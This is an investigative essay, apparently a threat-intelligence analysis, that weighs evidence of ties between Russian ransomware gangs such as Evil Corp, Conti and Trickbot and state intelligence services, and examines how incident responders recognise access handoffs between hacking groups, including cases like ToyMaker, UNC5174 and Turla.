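The NCA's claim that Ryzhenkov was "Beverley", a customer of the ransomware group LockBit, is easier to check. The agency identified him using data from LockBit's own systems. British authorities said he had attacked as many as 60 organisations and tried to extort $100 million from them, according to Bloomberg. Security companies had found signs of a link between Evil Corp and LockBit two years before the NCA's announcement. Mandiant reported in June 2022 that hackers connected to Evil Corp were working with LockBit, though LockBit denied it. CrowdStrike says it found a connection in October 2022 by examining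 cryptocurrency payments and malware.

This is a good reason to trust the NCA on Evil Corp's criminal business but a weaker one to trust it on the group's dealings with spies, because seized ransomware servers contain a lot about victims and payments and probably very little about the FSB.

The official documents also contain ordinary mistakes. OFSI gives Yakubets's date of birth as 10 June 1986, the same date it gives for his associate Denis Gusev and less than five months after the date it gives for Yakubets's brother. OFAC gives 20 May 1987. OFSI probably copied Gusev's date by mistake. The error has no bearing on the claims about the FSB.

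The NCA wanted to disrupt the group as well as inform the public, and it noted with approval that the 2019 sanctions had "bred mistrust and paranoia" among the hackers. After running a 30-hour countdown like those ransomware groups use to threaten victims, it announced its findings on LockBit's website, which it had seized in February. The foreign secretary, David Lammy, used the occasion to accuse Vladimir Putin of building a "corrupt mafia state".

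Officials who want to disrupt criminals have a reason to publish whatever will embarrass the criminals most, and to describe it in broad terms. They have less reason to invent something, because Yakubets and his colleagues know what work they did for the state, and a false story would show them how little the British knew. The governments also had plenty of other grounds for sanctions.

Some of the claims are cautious, which also makes invention less likely. An official inventing a link to the FSB would probably have said that Yakubets had a licence, not that he was applying for one. Western officials also told The Record that the case was an exception in Russian cybercrime, although a more alarming message would have suited Lammy's speech better.

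No court is likely to settle the matter soon. The United States charged Ryzhenkov in 2024 with computer fraud and conspiracy to launder money in connection with BitPaymer, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Unseals Indictment of Evil Corp Member*. Prosecutors may have left out espionage charges because they had no evidence of it against him, or because fraud is easier to prove without exposing secret sources. The Russian embassy in London did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the British claims.

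Yakubets probably did some work for the FSB around 2017. The Treasury described this work specifically and included it in the legal grounds for sanctioning him, and his business and family connections make it plausible. The NCA's claim about attacks on NATO allies is also credible, but much harder to assess without knowing what the group did or whom it targeted. There is little basis for saying that he worked for the SVR or the GRU.

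### Since October 2024

Later sanctions have added little about Evil Corp's work for the state. The Insider's *ЕС ввел санкции против девяти человек и четырех организаций за российские кибератаки* reports that by July 2026 the European Union had sanctioned nine people over Russian cyberattacks. One was Vitaly Kovalev, a leader of the Trickbot group who had once worked with Yakubets. None of the nine appears on the American or British Evil Corp lists. The EU said Russia's hacking network includes criminal groups acting under the state's direction or control, a broader claim than the Western officials made to The Record in 2024.

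Yakubets was still out of reach of American law enforcement in early 2026. The United States had been offering $5 million for information leading to his arrest since 2019, when it was the largest reward the country had ever offered for a cybercriminal.

Radio Svoboda reports that since 2023 Benderskiy and his partners have been rescuing a bankrupt Moscow research institute that makes satellite communications systems and has worked on electronics for aircraft missiles. In December 2025 a Russian business website described him as chairman of the institute's board. In the mid-2010s, long before he arrived, the institute founded a company that developed software for breaking into mobile phones. Some of the other businesses connected with him sell protection against hackers. His position at the institute suggests that he is still on good terms with the Russian state, but it isn't evidence of what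 his son-in-law did for the FSB in 2017.

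## Leaked messages: Conti, Trickbot and the Russian security services

Neither Britain nor the United States has published a message between Evil Corp and a Russian intelligence officer. But in February and March 2022, anonymous leakers published hundreds of thousands of messages from two other Russian hacking operations, Conti and Trickbot. A few of them concern the Russian state. Some look like requests for stolen information, but none shows anyone delivering it.

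Trickbot began as malware for stealing banking passwords, and its operators later used it to get ransomware into company networks. Many of the same people worked for Conti, a ransomware operation, and both groups had a boss who called himself Stern. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) describes an organisation with recruiters, testers and negotiators, where some programmers did not at first know they were working for criminals. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022) reports that more than 100 people worked there in July 2021, for an average of about $1,800 a month. Most of them would have had no way of knowing whether Stern talked to the FSB.

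### What leaked, and from whom

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Conti announced its "full support of Russian government". Two days later, a Twitter account called ContiLeaks started publishing the group's chat messages from Jabber and Rocket.Chat. About a week later, an account called trickleaks started publishing Trickbot's messages, according to Security Magazine.

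| Collection | Period covered | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Conti on Jabber, earlier part | 21 June to 16 November 2020 | — |
| Conti on Jabber, later part | January 2021 to February 2022, with gaps | 60,694 messages in the first file released |
| Conti on Rocket.Chat | 31 August 2020 to 26 February 2022 | Six servers |
| Trickbot | June 2020 to at least November 2021 | About 250,000 messages |

Anvilogic's *Conti's Chats Leaked* (2022) gives the count for the first Conti file. The Trickbot figure comes from the British company Cyjax, as reported in CyberScoop's *A look inside Russian cybercrime syndicate TrickBot reveals an organized, potent adversary*. Cyjax called the Trickbot leak more than four times the size of Conti's, but this is true only of the first Conti file. There is no agreed total, partly because the two collections overlap.

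Nobody has established who the leakers were. Most accounts describe the ContiLeaks leaker as a Ukrainian security researcher with access to the gang's systems. *Conti ransomware gang chats leaked by pro-Ukrainian member* (Dissent, 2022) quotes a report in The Record that a member of the gang, probably Ukrainian, had hacked its chat server. Rapid7 guessed from the amount of material that the source was a very senior member or several disgruntled partners (*Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022). The trickleaks account claimed in its profile to "have evidence of FSB's cooperation" with Trickbot members. Both leakers therefore probably wanted to damage the gang, and at least one wanted readers to connect it with the FSB.

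There is good evidence that the messages as a whole are genuine:

- Two security companies that followed the gang, AdvIntel and Hold Security, vouched for the first Conti file.
- The American security company Trellix compared server addresses in the messages with ones it had already linked to Trickbot. Many matched, and a good number of the servers were still running.
- In September 2020 the US National Security Agency secretly took control of the Trickbot botnet. Krebs on Security found that in the leaked messages the gang's leaders notice something badly wrong within a few hours.
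- KELA found more than 40 victims in the conversations whose names had also appeared on Conti's leak site.
- Members reacted to the leak by wiping servers and moving to other chat systems.

These checks do not cover the individual lines about the Russian state. Someone who wanted to incriminate the FSB would have needed to add only a few sentences to a real archive. There is no sign that anyone did, and a forger would probably have written something more explicit than the vague, often joking remarks that researchers found.

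Missing messages are a bigger problem. Check Point Research found that some conversations had gaps, members had encrypted others, and team leaders sent most of their reports through encrypted chat or private note-sharing services. The Jabber collection also has nothing from mid-November 2020 to late January 2021. Leaders who encrypted staff reports would probably have been at least as careful with messages about intelligence officers.

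### Two "offices" and a military contractor

The earliest conversations about the state date from the summer of 2020. Around mid-July, the gang broke into Academi, an American private military company formerly called Blackwater, and several related firms, according to Trellix's *Conti Leaks*. Stern told his staff they were mainly looking for chats, contracts, personal details, emails and accounts.

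Stern talked with Professor, who ran the technical side of many attacks, about what they needed from Academi. Trellix concludes from this conversation that the request came from one of two "offices" for which the gang sometimes did unpaid favours. The hackers called these favours "pioneering", after the Soviet youth organisation, and compared them to the work of Cozy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments link to the SVR.

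"Office" is ambiguous in these messages, but Trellix's reading is the better one here. Check Point Research found that the gang had several offices of its own in 2020, two of them for staff who dealt with victims. A manager called Target ran them, and much of his correspondence was about their costs. But the gang's own negotiators would hardly have needed favours, and nobody would have compared them to Cozy Bear. Trellix's reading does not show which agencies the two offices were, or whether the gang dealt with them directly.

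Trellix thinks one of them was probably the St Petersburg branch of the FSB, because Target mentioned Liteyny Avenue to Professor. The branch has its headquarters at number 4, in a building known as the Big House. This is suggestive, but Target managed office space and might have had other reasons to mention a street in central St Petersburg.

According to the magazine Wired, Professor told Stern that "they" wanted a lot of information about Covid, and that Cozy Bear was already working through a list. He also mentioned a long-term project and the possibility of help in the future. Kimberly Goody, an analyst at the security company Mandiant, thought he meant help if the police came after the gang.

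The remark about Covid may have come from inside knowledge or from the news, because on 16 July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada publicly accused Cozy Bear of trying to steal vaccine research. Professor's reference to what "they" wanted is more significant because it implies a customer. Goody's reading of the promised help is plausible, but the offer was vague and Professor was reporting it second-hand.

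Even if an agency did ask for Academi's documents, the break-in may not have been its idea. The ransomware group Maze, which was working with Stern's gang at the time, was negotiating with one of the victims, so the hackers were also after a ransom. Stern's request was close to what Conti told its members to look for in any attack. The agency may have asked for a share of the files only after learning that the gang was inside a military contractor.

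Stern's gang also considered pursuing government targets more systematically. In July 2020 Target proposed a team for attacking the US public sector. Its members would read documents already stolen from other victims, use payments and letters to identify the government bodies these victims dealt with, and rank those bodies by priority. Target wrote that if this mission was important, the existing approach was not consistent enough. KELA could not tell whether Stern ever set up the team. At some point Target also told Stern that they had infected more than 30 military companies and a few agencies, including the US Environmental Protection Agency.

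Target's plan would have suited an intelligence service, because it turned the proceeds of ordinary crime into a list of espionage targets. But a gang hoping to extort government suppliers might have made the same plan. Target's use of the word "mission" makes the involvement of an intelligence service slightly more likely, but he did not say who had given them the mission.

In August 2020 a stranger hacked one of Stern's servers and left a note asking him to get in touch. When they spoke, the stranger asked whether the gang took requests to break into particular networks, and what the gang had to do with "US hacks". Stern suspected the stranger was a researcher or a government hacker. A colleague called electronic had previously received questions about an election, probably the American one. Apparently more than one outsider wanted to know whether the gang took commissions.

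### The Bellingcat mailbox

The best-known conversation, on 9 April 2021, concerned Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists that had identified FSB officers who followed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned in 2020. The Intercept published the messages with their timestamps.

At 18:13 UTC a manager called mango asked Professor whether "we" were really interested in such data, and added, "are we patriots or what?" Professor replied that of course they were. At 18:31 mango sent him part of a conversation he had just had with a hacker called johnyboy77.

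In that conversation, johnyboy77 said he had the email and passwords of someone at Bellingcat who worked on Russia and Ukraine, and that the access still worked. Mango told him to copy the correspondence, or at least take screenshots, because he needed specifics to discuss. Johnyboy77 said he was downloading files and wrote "NAVALNI FSB". Four minutes after receiving this, Professor asked why they did not just copy everything.

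Researchers have explained these messages in very different ways:

- Rapid7 says they indicate that the FSB was involved in some of the gang's funding and wanted the Navalny files.
- John Fokker of Trellix, in The Record's *Inside Conti leaks*, takes "Navalny FSB" as the name of a folder for the stolen material. He says the conversation might indicate a relationship with the state, but that nobody knows whether the state guided the hackers.
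- Russian-speaking researchers who worked on Forescout's *Analysis of Conti Leaks* (2022) think mango and Professor were discussing whether to publish the emails out of patriotism.

The published lines don't support Rapid7's claim about funding, because they contain no mention of payment. "NAVALNI FSB" is most likely the name of a file or folder in the mailbox. Bellingcat's investigation was about the FSB and Navalny, so a contributor would naturally have files with both words in the title. The phrase therefore describes what johnyboy77 had found and doesn't identify a customer.

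The timing also counts against the idea that the FSB ordered the hack of Bellingcat. Johnyboy77 already had the mailbox when mango, a manager, asked whether they were interested in it. A hacker carrying out an order would not normally need to find out whether anyone wanted the result. Mango may not have known about an order given to Professor or Stern, but then johnyboy77 would have had to get it from someone other than mango. It seems more likely that johnyboy77 came across something valuable and mango wondered what to do with it.

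According to ISH's *A show of support for Russia's government exposes data*, a later message reminded a colleague not to forget about Navalny, because the "chief" was "waiting for details". This is the closest thing to a request in the episode. The chief was probably Stern, since he ran the gang. He may have wanted the files for a contact at the FSB or hoped to make money from them.

### Grozev's anonymous tip

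The conversation can be checked against one outside account. On 28 February 2022, the day after the first leak, Christo Grozev, Bellingcat's executive director, wrote on Twitter that his organisation had received an anonymous warning the previous year. The tipster said a global crime group "acting on an FSB order" had hacked one of Bellingcat's contributors and wanted only material about the Navalny investigation. Grozev said Bellingcat had then greatly improved its security.

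If Grozev's account is right, the warning reached Bellingcat before the messages became public, so the tipster could not have taken it from press coverage of the leak. The tipster also correctly described the group as criminal, the victim as an individual contributor, and the hackers as interested in Navalny. This makes it much more likely that the break-in happened.

But the tip and the leak may not be independent evidence about the FSB, because the tipster may have been reading the same messages. By early 2022 somebody with access to the gang's chat server was willing to expose the gang, and that person or another insider could have warned Bellingcat in 2021. The tipster might have seen "NAVALNI FSB" and concluded, as Rapid7 later did, that the FSB was the customer.

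The tip conflicts with the leaked messages on one point, because the tipster said the hackers wanted only the Navalny material, while Professor suggested copying everything. The tipster may have been an insider describing a specific order, and Professor may have been greedy and wanted more. Or the tipster may have exaggerated. Grozev did not publish the warning, say when in 2021 it arrived or describe any examination of the contributor's mailbox, so outsiders cannot determine the reason for the difference.

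The FSB had an obvious reason to want Bellingcat's files, which might have revealed how the journalists identified its officers. The gang may well have passed them on. The evidence supports the claims that the files were stolen and that the gang's leaders were interested in them, but the only source for an FSB order is an unidentified person.

### What the staff believed about Stern

Other conversations are about protection. In October 2021 two people accused of developing Trickbot, Alla Witte and Vladimir Dunaev, appeared in an American court. The press reported this on 1 November, and some members then found they could not get into the group's cryptocurrency wallets. A tester called brooks worried that the arrests had exposed them.

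Silver, who seems to have been a senior member, reassured him. Silver wrote that there would be problems, but they would be excused. The interior ministry would expect to be paid off, while the FSB and SVR were either on their side or neutral. Nisos' *Trickbot in Light of Trickleaks Data* (2023), which quotes the exchange, adds in brackets that the Russian government would excuse them. That is a reasonable reading, but silver does not say so in the quoted text.

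Silver was right to be wary of the interior ministry, which runs the ordinary police. On 3 November 2021 a recruiter called kagas told Stern that Russian police had reopened an old case against them at the request of the United States. The police were interested in people connected with Trickbot. Kagas was in touch with lawyers and thought they should "lay low" until 13 November. Any protection the gang had did not stop the police from investigating it, though it may have stopped them from going further.

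Later that month two members called manuel and angelo discussed Stern. Angelo described him as their link to people at about the level of an FSB department head. Manuel agreed, but wondered whether Stern was merely a "target", which Nisos explains as someone the FSB controlled. Angelo told another colleague that Stern was close to the FSB or a similar body and worked for "Pu", presumably President Putin. He also thought that without Stern they would all have ended up like REvil, a rival ransomware group whose members Russian police arrested in January 2022.

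Angelo was a tester and programmer, so he was probably repeating gossip. Manuel, who also used the name bentley, is a better witness because he was one of the most senior technical managers and in constant contact with the leaders. But even he was guessing about what kind of relationship Stern had. Nisos found no direct link between the gang and the Russian government in the Trickbot messages it examined, and says only that several members probably believed there was one.

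Stern had a reason to encourage this belief whether or not it was true. American prosecutors had begun to catch his staff, and people who think their boss has friends in the FSB are less likely to leave. But the rumour cannot have been only a way to keep staff, because manuel had worked closely with Stern and still found it credible.

Some of the other remarks that researchers have collected were probably jokes and are hardly evidence. Target told a colleague that he would get a reward in the Kremlin if they had really encrypted the files of Credit One Bank, an American lender. A tester called basil was asked whether he was from the FSB and replied that he had serious intelligence about activity on the Ukrainian border. This was a week before the invasion, when newspapers around the world were reporting on the Russian troops there.

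### An independent gang or part of the state?

Within weeks of the leak, journalists and researchers disagreed about Conti's ties to the Russian government. The Intercept wrote that Conti appeared to be "an independent criminal enterprise without formal ties to the Russian government". A report reproduced by The Verge Today said the messages seemed to confirm a chain of command from Russian intelligence to Conti.

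The Intercept's judgement rests mainly on the last month of messages, most of which came from a general chat room. One member explained that this room was for talk about women and that work belonged elsewhere, so an order from the FSB would not have appeared there. In the same article, The Intercept said that the older Bellingcat messages seemed to show Conti acting on an FSB order. The two statements are compatible if "without formal ties" means only that the gang was not part of the government.

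The claim about a chain of command is weaker. It relies on Grozev's account of the Bellingcat episode. In a chain of command, officers would regularly give orders to the gang's leaders, who would pass them on to the hackers, but the leaked messages contain at most a few such requests in about 20 months.

Fokker became more confident as he read on. In early March he told The Record that some contact between Conti and the state was his "running hypothesis". By the end of the month, Fokker and Tologonov (2022) called Conti a "government backed" gang with a strategic alliance to an intelligence apparatus. Their full report added the Academi conversations, which point to an outside customer. But "government backed" suggests money or equipment from the state, and the conversations do not describe either. In February 2022 a manager told Conti's staff that the boss had gone into hiding and there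 was not enough money to pay their salaries.

Trellix identified 103 potential victims in the messages. One was a government agency, twelve were healthcare organisations, and most of the rest were ordinary companies. These figures support The Intercept less than they first seem to, because Trellix found most of the names through links to ZoomInfo, a database the gang used to look up a victim's revenue before choosing a ransom. Hackers who only wanted to read a victim's documents would have had no reason to look up its revenue, so this method would miss many espionage targets, probably including a good number of the 30 military companies that Target mentioned.

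The evidence best fits a view between these two, in which Stern, and perhaps Professor and Target, had some contact with one or more security services and occasionally did them favours, while everyone else worked for money, mostly unaware of these dealings. This would explain why the same archive contains a discussion of what an "office" wanted from Academi and thousands of messages about salaries and antivirus software.

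### Sanctions and the identity of Stern

On 9 February 2023, Britain and the United States sanctioned seven alleged Trickbot members. The US Treasury said that current members of the group were associated with Russian intelligence services, and that the group's preparations in 2020 had matched the aims of the Russian state. British officials thought it almost certain that Conti's main motive was money, highly likely that key members had links to the intelligence services, and likely that those services had given them tasks.

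The statement officially supports the view that a few leaders were in contact with the state, but it can't count as separate confirmation of what the leaked messages suggest. The messages had been public for almost a year by then, and neither government explained how much of its assessment came from them. The Treasury's reference to preparations in 2020 could easily describe Target's plan for the US public sector. The governments may also have had intercepts or informants, as they may have had for Evil Corp.

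One of the seven was Vitaly Kovalev, the former associate of Yakubets whom the European Union later sanctioned too. American officials identified him as bentley based on his use of the name in 2009 and 2010. Nisos disagreed. In June 2020 bentley had given a colleague a contact address that Nisos traced to another Russian, Maksim Galochkin, though it could not rule out that both men had used the name at different times. In September 2023 the two governments sanctioned 11 more people, and the Treasury attributed the name Bentley to Galochkin.

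In 2025 an anonymous leaker called GangExposed claimed that Kovalev was in fact Stern, and German police later confirmed this, according to ITPro. Apostol (2025) also reports the German confirmation in *Notorious Conti and Trickbot Ransomware Operators Exposed in Massive Data Leak*. The identification fits the leaked messages. In November 2021 bentley, writing as manuel, speculated about Stern's relationship with the FSB, which would have been odd if bentley were Stern.

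Identifying Stern as Kovalev makes it easier to investigate what he did for the FSB, though it does not reveal the answer. Police can now look into Kovalev's meetings, travel and money, whereas before they had only a nickname.

GangExposed also named Professor as Vladimir Kvitko and said he had moved from Moscow to Dubai in 2020. If this is right, one of the two men who discussed requests from an "office" spent much of the period outside Russia. He would have needed less protection from the Russian police than Stern did, and an officer would have found it harder to threaten him. This identification is less certain because the German confirmation covered only Kovalev.

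### The Black Basta messages

In February 2025 someone leaked about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a ransomware group that appeared in 2022. Researchers identified its Russian leader as tramp, whom Forescout described as Conti's second boss.

Armenian police arrested him in Yerevan in June 2024, but he escaped within days. According to Trellix's analysis of the messages, he later told a colleague that he had contacted high-ranking officials and that they had arranged a safe route home.

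Tramp was describing his own experience, so his claim is better evidence of protection than angelo's gossip about Stern. But he had a reason to boast, because his staff had just learned that their leader could be arrested abroad. Officials may have rescued him because he paid them, because he was useful to an intelligence service, or because Russia generally opposes the extradition of its citizens to the United States. He did not say that he had worked for them or given anyone stolen data in return.

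### What happened to the stolen files

These leaks record what hackers said to each other, and none includes a conversation with an intelligence officer. Stern would have dealt with any FSB contact privately, and his staff would have seen only the instructions he passed on. The archive can therefore contain an instruction to look for Academi's contracts but no trace of the person who wanted them. The leaked i-Soon documents, by contrast, came from a company that openly did business with Chinese agencies.

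Delivery is even harder to confirm. Johnyboy77 said he was downloading the Bellingcat files, but the published messages do not show whether he finished, where he put them or who opened them. Conti's hackers did not always copy everything they claimed. KELA found a negotiator complaining that colleagues had not downloaded all the files on a list that the gang later showed to a victim. In another case, he said they had taken only 8 gigabytes, less than the gang had told the victim.

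Some of the missing evidence may have existed in March 2022. ContiLeaks also published login details for servers where the gang reportedly stored stolen files. Rapid7 chose not to use them and strongly advised others not to, which was sensible, since entering someone else's server without permission is usually illegal. Within days Conti was taking down the exposed servers. A copy of their contents might have shown whether the gang had the Bellingcat contributor's emails, but it would not have shown that the FSB received them unless an officer had logged in to collect them.

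## Incident investigations: access passing between groups

Leaked chats can show hackers discussing what a state wanted without showing whether the state got it. Incident responders, who examine hacked networks, can often see that access passed from one group to another, but they rarely learn the terms.

### How responders recognise a handoff

One unusually well-documented handoff did not involve a state. In 2023 Cisco Talos, the security research team of the American technology company Cisco, investigated a break-in. In the first six days, the intruders took over a server, copied passwords and installed LAGTOY, a custom-made backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return). Then nothing happened for almost three weeks. When the activity resumed, the intruders were behaving like Cactus, a known ransomware group, and within days they launched a ransomware attack.

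Talos considered three explanations. Cactus might have carried out the whole attack, two unrelated groups might have broken into the same organisation, or another group might have passed its access to Cactus. Four observations helped to decide between them:

- The early intruders relied on custom tools and the later ones mostly on tools that anyone can get. Talos found no tools or servers in common.
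- Ransomware groups usually hurry once they are inside a network, so three idle weeks were out of character for Cactus.
- The early intruders took only passwords, which are easy to sell, while the later ones wanted a ransom.
- The later intruders got in with the same passwords that the early ones had stolen.

The different tools, the gap and the change of aim are all evidence against Cactus having done everything, but they fit a coincidence about as well as a handoff. Only the reused passwords connect the two stages, and they do not rule out a middleman.

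Talos recognised LAGTOY as a backdoor that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, had already linked to a group whose break-ins often came before other gangs' ransomware attacks. This link helped Talos conclude with high confidence that the group, which it calls ToyMaker, had provided Cactus's access. Talos also took the three-week gap as a sign that ToyMaker had no buyer ready.

Early in the investigation, Talos wondered whether the intruders were spies, because they used their own tools and none of the usual criminal malware. If the victim had removed them in the second week, ToyMaker's break-in might have remained a suspected espionage case.

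Talos warns that signs like these are reasons to look for a handoff but do not prove one. In a suspected handoff to a state, responders also have to establish that the second group works for a government. They usually do this by comparing the group's malware with malware from earlier attacks, so a mistake about who carried out those attacks can carry over into the new case.

### What else can look like a handoff

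Criminals often pay a distributor to deliver their malware, and the distributor may serve several customers from the same servers. If a spy agency and a bank thief use the same distributor, their malware will reach victims by the same route and may end up on the same machines. An investigator could easily mistake the two customers for partners.

TA571 is a group that sends spam to spread other people's malware. According to Cisco Talos, it has delivered malware associated with Asylum Ambuscade, a group that has engaged in both crime for profit and espionage. Investigators can therefore infer little about what a customer wanted from TA571's involvement in an attack.

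A single group with two aims is harder to rule out, because it can produce all four signs that Talos found in the ToyMaker case. Suppose a government hacker breaks into a company for work, then returns a month later to rob it, using different tools so that his employer won't notice. A responder will find two toolsets, a month's gap, a change of aim and the same stolen password, even though nothing has passed between groups. This possibility is realistic, because in April 2026 Cisco Talos judged it likely that some state hackers had carried out operations for personal profit alongside their spying.

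Looking at other victims is probably the best way to tell the difference. Before Cactus, ToyMaker's break-ins had preceded attacks with two other kinds of ransomware, Maze and Egregor. A supplier changing customers seems a much more likely explanation for this than one group repeatedly changing its second identity.

Late detection can also look like a gap in activity. In 2024 Microsoft examined Ukrainian military devices that Russian spies had reached through a criminal botnet. Microsoft's antivirus program was off on several of the devices when they were first infected, so the company did not see the spies' software until weeks or months later. An investigator who had only the alert dates could have mistaken this delay for a pause between one group's activity and the other's.

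### Handoffs in 22 seconds

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a review of the company's investigations, reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its handoff of access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the first infection. This leaves no time to negotiate a sale, so the two must have made an arrangement beforehand.

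Handoffs appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These figures include only the handoffs that investigators recognised.

The median probably fell more because suppliers changed their method than because they got faster. They increasingly deliver a partner's malware directly instead of selling access on forums. A broker who still advertises on a forum may take as long to find a buyer as ToyMaker did.

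The figures concern criminals, not states. Mandiant describes a trend within cybercrime, and Google Cloud (2026), in an article for government readers, defines the 22 seconds as the time between an access broker's foothold and the handoff to a ransomware operator. The sample may include a few cases involving a state, but the median does not measure how quickly access reaches an intelligence service.

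The trend could still make handoffs to states harder to detect. If a spy agency became a regular customer of one of these suppliers, its malware might arrive within seconds of the break-in, leaving no delay for responders to notice. They would have to rely on recognising the agency's malware, which would be difficult if the agency had also bought it from criminals.

### Three kinds of access broker

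In 2025 Cisco Talos proposed three categories for groups that regularly break into networks and pass the access on. Financially motivated groups sell to whoever pays, which occasionally includes state hackers, whether or not the sellers know it. State-sponsored groups open networks for other hackers working for the same government. Opportunistic groups do both. For instance, a government contractor might break into a network for an agency and resell the access once the official job is over.

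Talos lists several differences between brokers who work for money and those who work for a state:

| | Financially motivated | State-sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Broad; a state's interest in them is usually a coincidence | Governments, infrastructure and strategic industries |
| What they steal first | Passwords | Sometimes emails and other data as well |
| How they pass on access | Often through forums and criminal markets | Privately, within closed partnerships |
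| When they pass it on | As soon as they can find a buyer | When the state wants it, which may be much later |
| Partners | Often many, of different kinds | Usually the same few groups |

Talos's example of a state-sponsored broker is ShroudedSnooper, an Iranian group that leaves web shells on its victims' servers for other Iranian state hackers to use. A web shell is a small program that lets someone control a server through a web page. One partner, Storm-0842, typically starts using the web shell right after it appears. But in a campaign against Israel, the handoff for one victim came more than a year after the break-in. A long delay between break-in and handoff can therefore mean that a criminal is looking for a buyer or that a state is waiting for a reason to act.

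The scheme's main weakness is that it depends on motive, which Talos has to infer from behaviour. Talos acknowledges that criminal and state brokers often use similar methods and tools. The scheme also doesn't separate criminals who supply states from those who don't. A broker who unknowingly sold to a spy agency would still count as financially motivated.

Talos also considers how closely the two groups work together and how much each knows about the other, which is more useful for judging a handoff. In its hypothetical example, a state group regularly acquires access to particular victims from TA571 without revealing its identity. Dokuchaev's arrangement with Baratov was similar.

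### UNC5174 and the Ministry of State Security

Talos's example of an opportunistic broker is UNC5174. This is Mandiant's label for a hacker, apparently one person, who uses the name Uteus on criminal forums and probably works from China. *Bringing Access Back* (Raggi, Aprahamian and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the hacker's campaigns.

In October 2023 UNC5174 began breaking into network equipment made by the American company F5, two days after researchers published a flaw in it. The hacker then tried to sell access to an American defence contractor's equipment, British government bodies and institutions in Asia. In February 2024 Uteus claimed on a forum to have broken into hundreds of organisations, mostly in the United States and Canada, through a flaw in the remote support program ScreenConnect. Mandiant confirmed several of these break-ins and judged with moderate confidence that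 the others had happened too.

After breaking into one F5 device, the hacker tried to patch the flaw with the manufacturer's own fix. Mandiant believes the hacker wanted to keep other intruders out. A broker has good reason to do this, because a buyer would pay less for access that strangers were already using. The precaution also suggests that coincidence is a serious alternative to a handoff, since hackers expect unrelated groups to exploit the same flaw.

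Mandiant thinks UNC5174 may be an MSS contractor, for two main reasons. First, the hacker claimed on forums to have a connection with the MSS and the tacit support of a hacking group linked to it. Second, UNC302 was targeting some of the same organisations at the time, including American defence and British government ones. Mandiant describes UNC302's members, whom the United States indicted in 2020, as known MSS access brokers.

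The hacker's claims are weak evidence, because a seller on a criminal forum can use a story about powerful friends to impress customers and discourage cheats. The overlap in targets is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the hacker's honesty, but two groups looking for vulnerable equipment at the same time could find some of the same victims by chance. Mandiant wrote that it could not establish a definitive connection.

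The attempts to sell access also cast some doubt on the idea that the MSS ordered these break-ins. A hacker with a contract for access to a British government network would not normally need to offer it to anyone else. The seller might have delivered the access to the MSS and then resold it, as Talos suggests contractors sometimes do, or he might have been working for himself and using the ministry's name.

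Mandiant did not observe a handoff, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Raggi and colleagues report attempts to sell access but do not describe a buyer, a payment or a second group entering a victim's network. None of the signs that connected ToyMaker with Cactus is available here.

Later accounts are less tentative. Talos wrote in 2025 that UNC5174's access went to state-sponsored groups, which then used it for long-term espionage, but it did not describe a network where this had happened. AAVAR, an association of antivirus researchers in Asia, published a summary of Talos's research which says the researchers had observed opportunistic attackers "reselling high-value targets to government entities" and selling the rest on the black market. An observed sale to a government would be much better evidence than anything Mandiant published about UNC5174, but the two posts in which Talos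 set out its scheme give no details of one.

UNC5174 was therefore very probably a broker, and may well have hoped to sell to the MSS. It is not publicly known whether the MSS bought anything from the hacker. i-Soon's alleged sales are stronger evidence that Chinese agencies buy from people who hack on their own initiative, although i-Soon was an established contractor.

### Turla's use of criminal infections

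The best-documented case of spies using computers that criminals had infected involves the Russian group Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard. American officials attribute the group to Center 16 of the FSB, a different unit from Dokuchaev's Center 18.

Turla's takeover of old Andromeda infections is the simpler example. SecurityWeek reports that several infected computers were still contacting their control servers, but only one received Turla's own malware, in September 2022. MITRE's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, records that several tools and tactics matched those from Turla's earlier operations.

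Turla did not need Andromeda's original operators to agree, because anyone could register the expired domain. John Hultquist, Mandiant's head of threat intelligence, told Computer Weekly that the method let Turla leave the conspicuous work of spreading malware to others while still choosing its victims. He added that Russian intelligence services can "buy or steal" access from criminals.

It is harder to tell which of these Turla did with Amadey, a criminal botnet that it used in March and April 2024. The criminals behind Amadey mostly used it to mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. According to Microsoft, Turla used it to reach devices associated with the Ukrainian military. Turla ran a survey program on the more interesting devices, such as those connected through Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukrainian front-line units commonly use. It then installed its own backdoors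 on devices that still looked worthwhile.

Microsoft thinks Turla either paid to use the Amadey botnet or secretly got into the control panels criminals used to run it. The only published clue is that Turla's installation program contacted a separate server that Turla controlled. Microsoft says this could mean Turla did not directly control the system that sent commands to the infected machines.

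That slightly favours a purchase, because hackers who had taken over the control panels could have sent their commands through them. But intruders who wanted to stay hidden from the botnet's owners might have used the panels as little as possible. This was an ordinary sale on a criminal market if Turla paid, or covert use if it broke in.

Turla also appears to have used access from Storm-1837, a group that targets Ukrainian drone pilots. In January 2024 Turla's malware appeared on a military device in Ukraine shortly after Storm-1837's backdoor had run there. Microsoft did not see the backdoor download the malware, but concluded from the timing that it probably had. Storm-1837 is based in Russia, but Microsoft does not describe it as criminal, so this may have been one group of Russian spies using another's access.

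Turla has sought stolen data as well as access. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that over seven years the group used tools or infrastructure belonging to at least six others, some criminal and some working for states. Turla also targeted servers where other hackers had stored data copied from their victims, to collect it for its own use. An intelligence service that does this can obtain all the data a thief has collected without paying or alerting him. The operation Microsoft describes in most detail targeted another state's hackers, so it is unclear how often Turla has taken data from criminals this way.

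Microsoft thinks other spies may copy the approach, but considers it less useful against well-defended networks because security staff are likely to notice one of the two intruders and remove both. This may help explain why Turla used criminal infections against individual military devices in Ukraine. Turla still had to check those devices for signs that Microsoft's antivirus program had noticed Amadey.

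### Iranian hackers and ransomware crews

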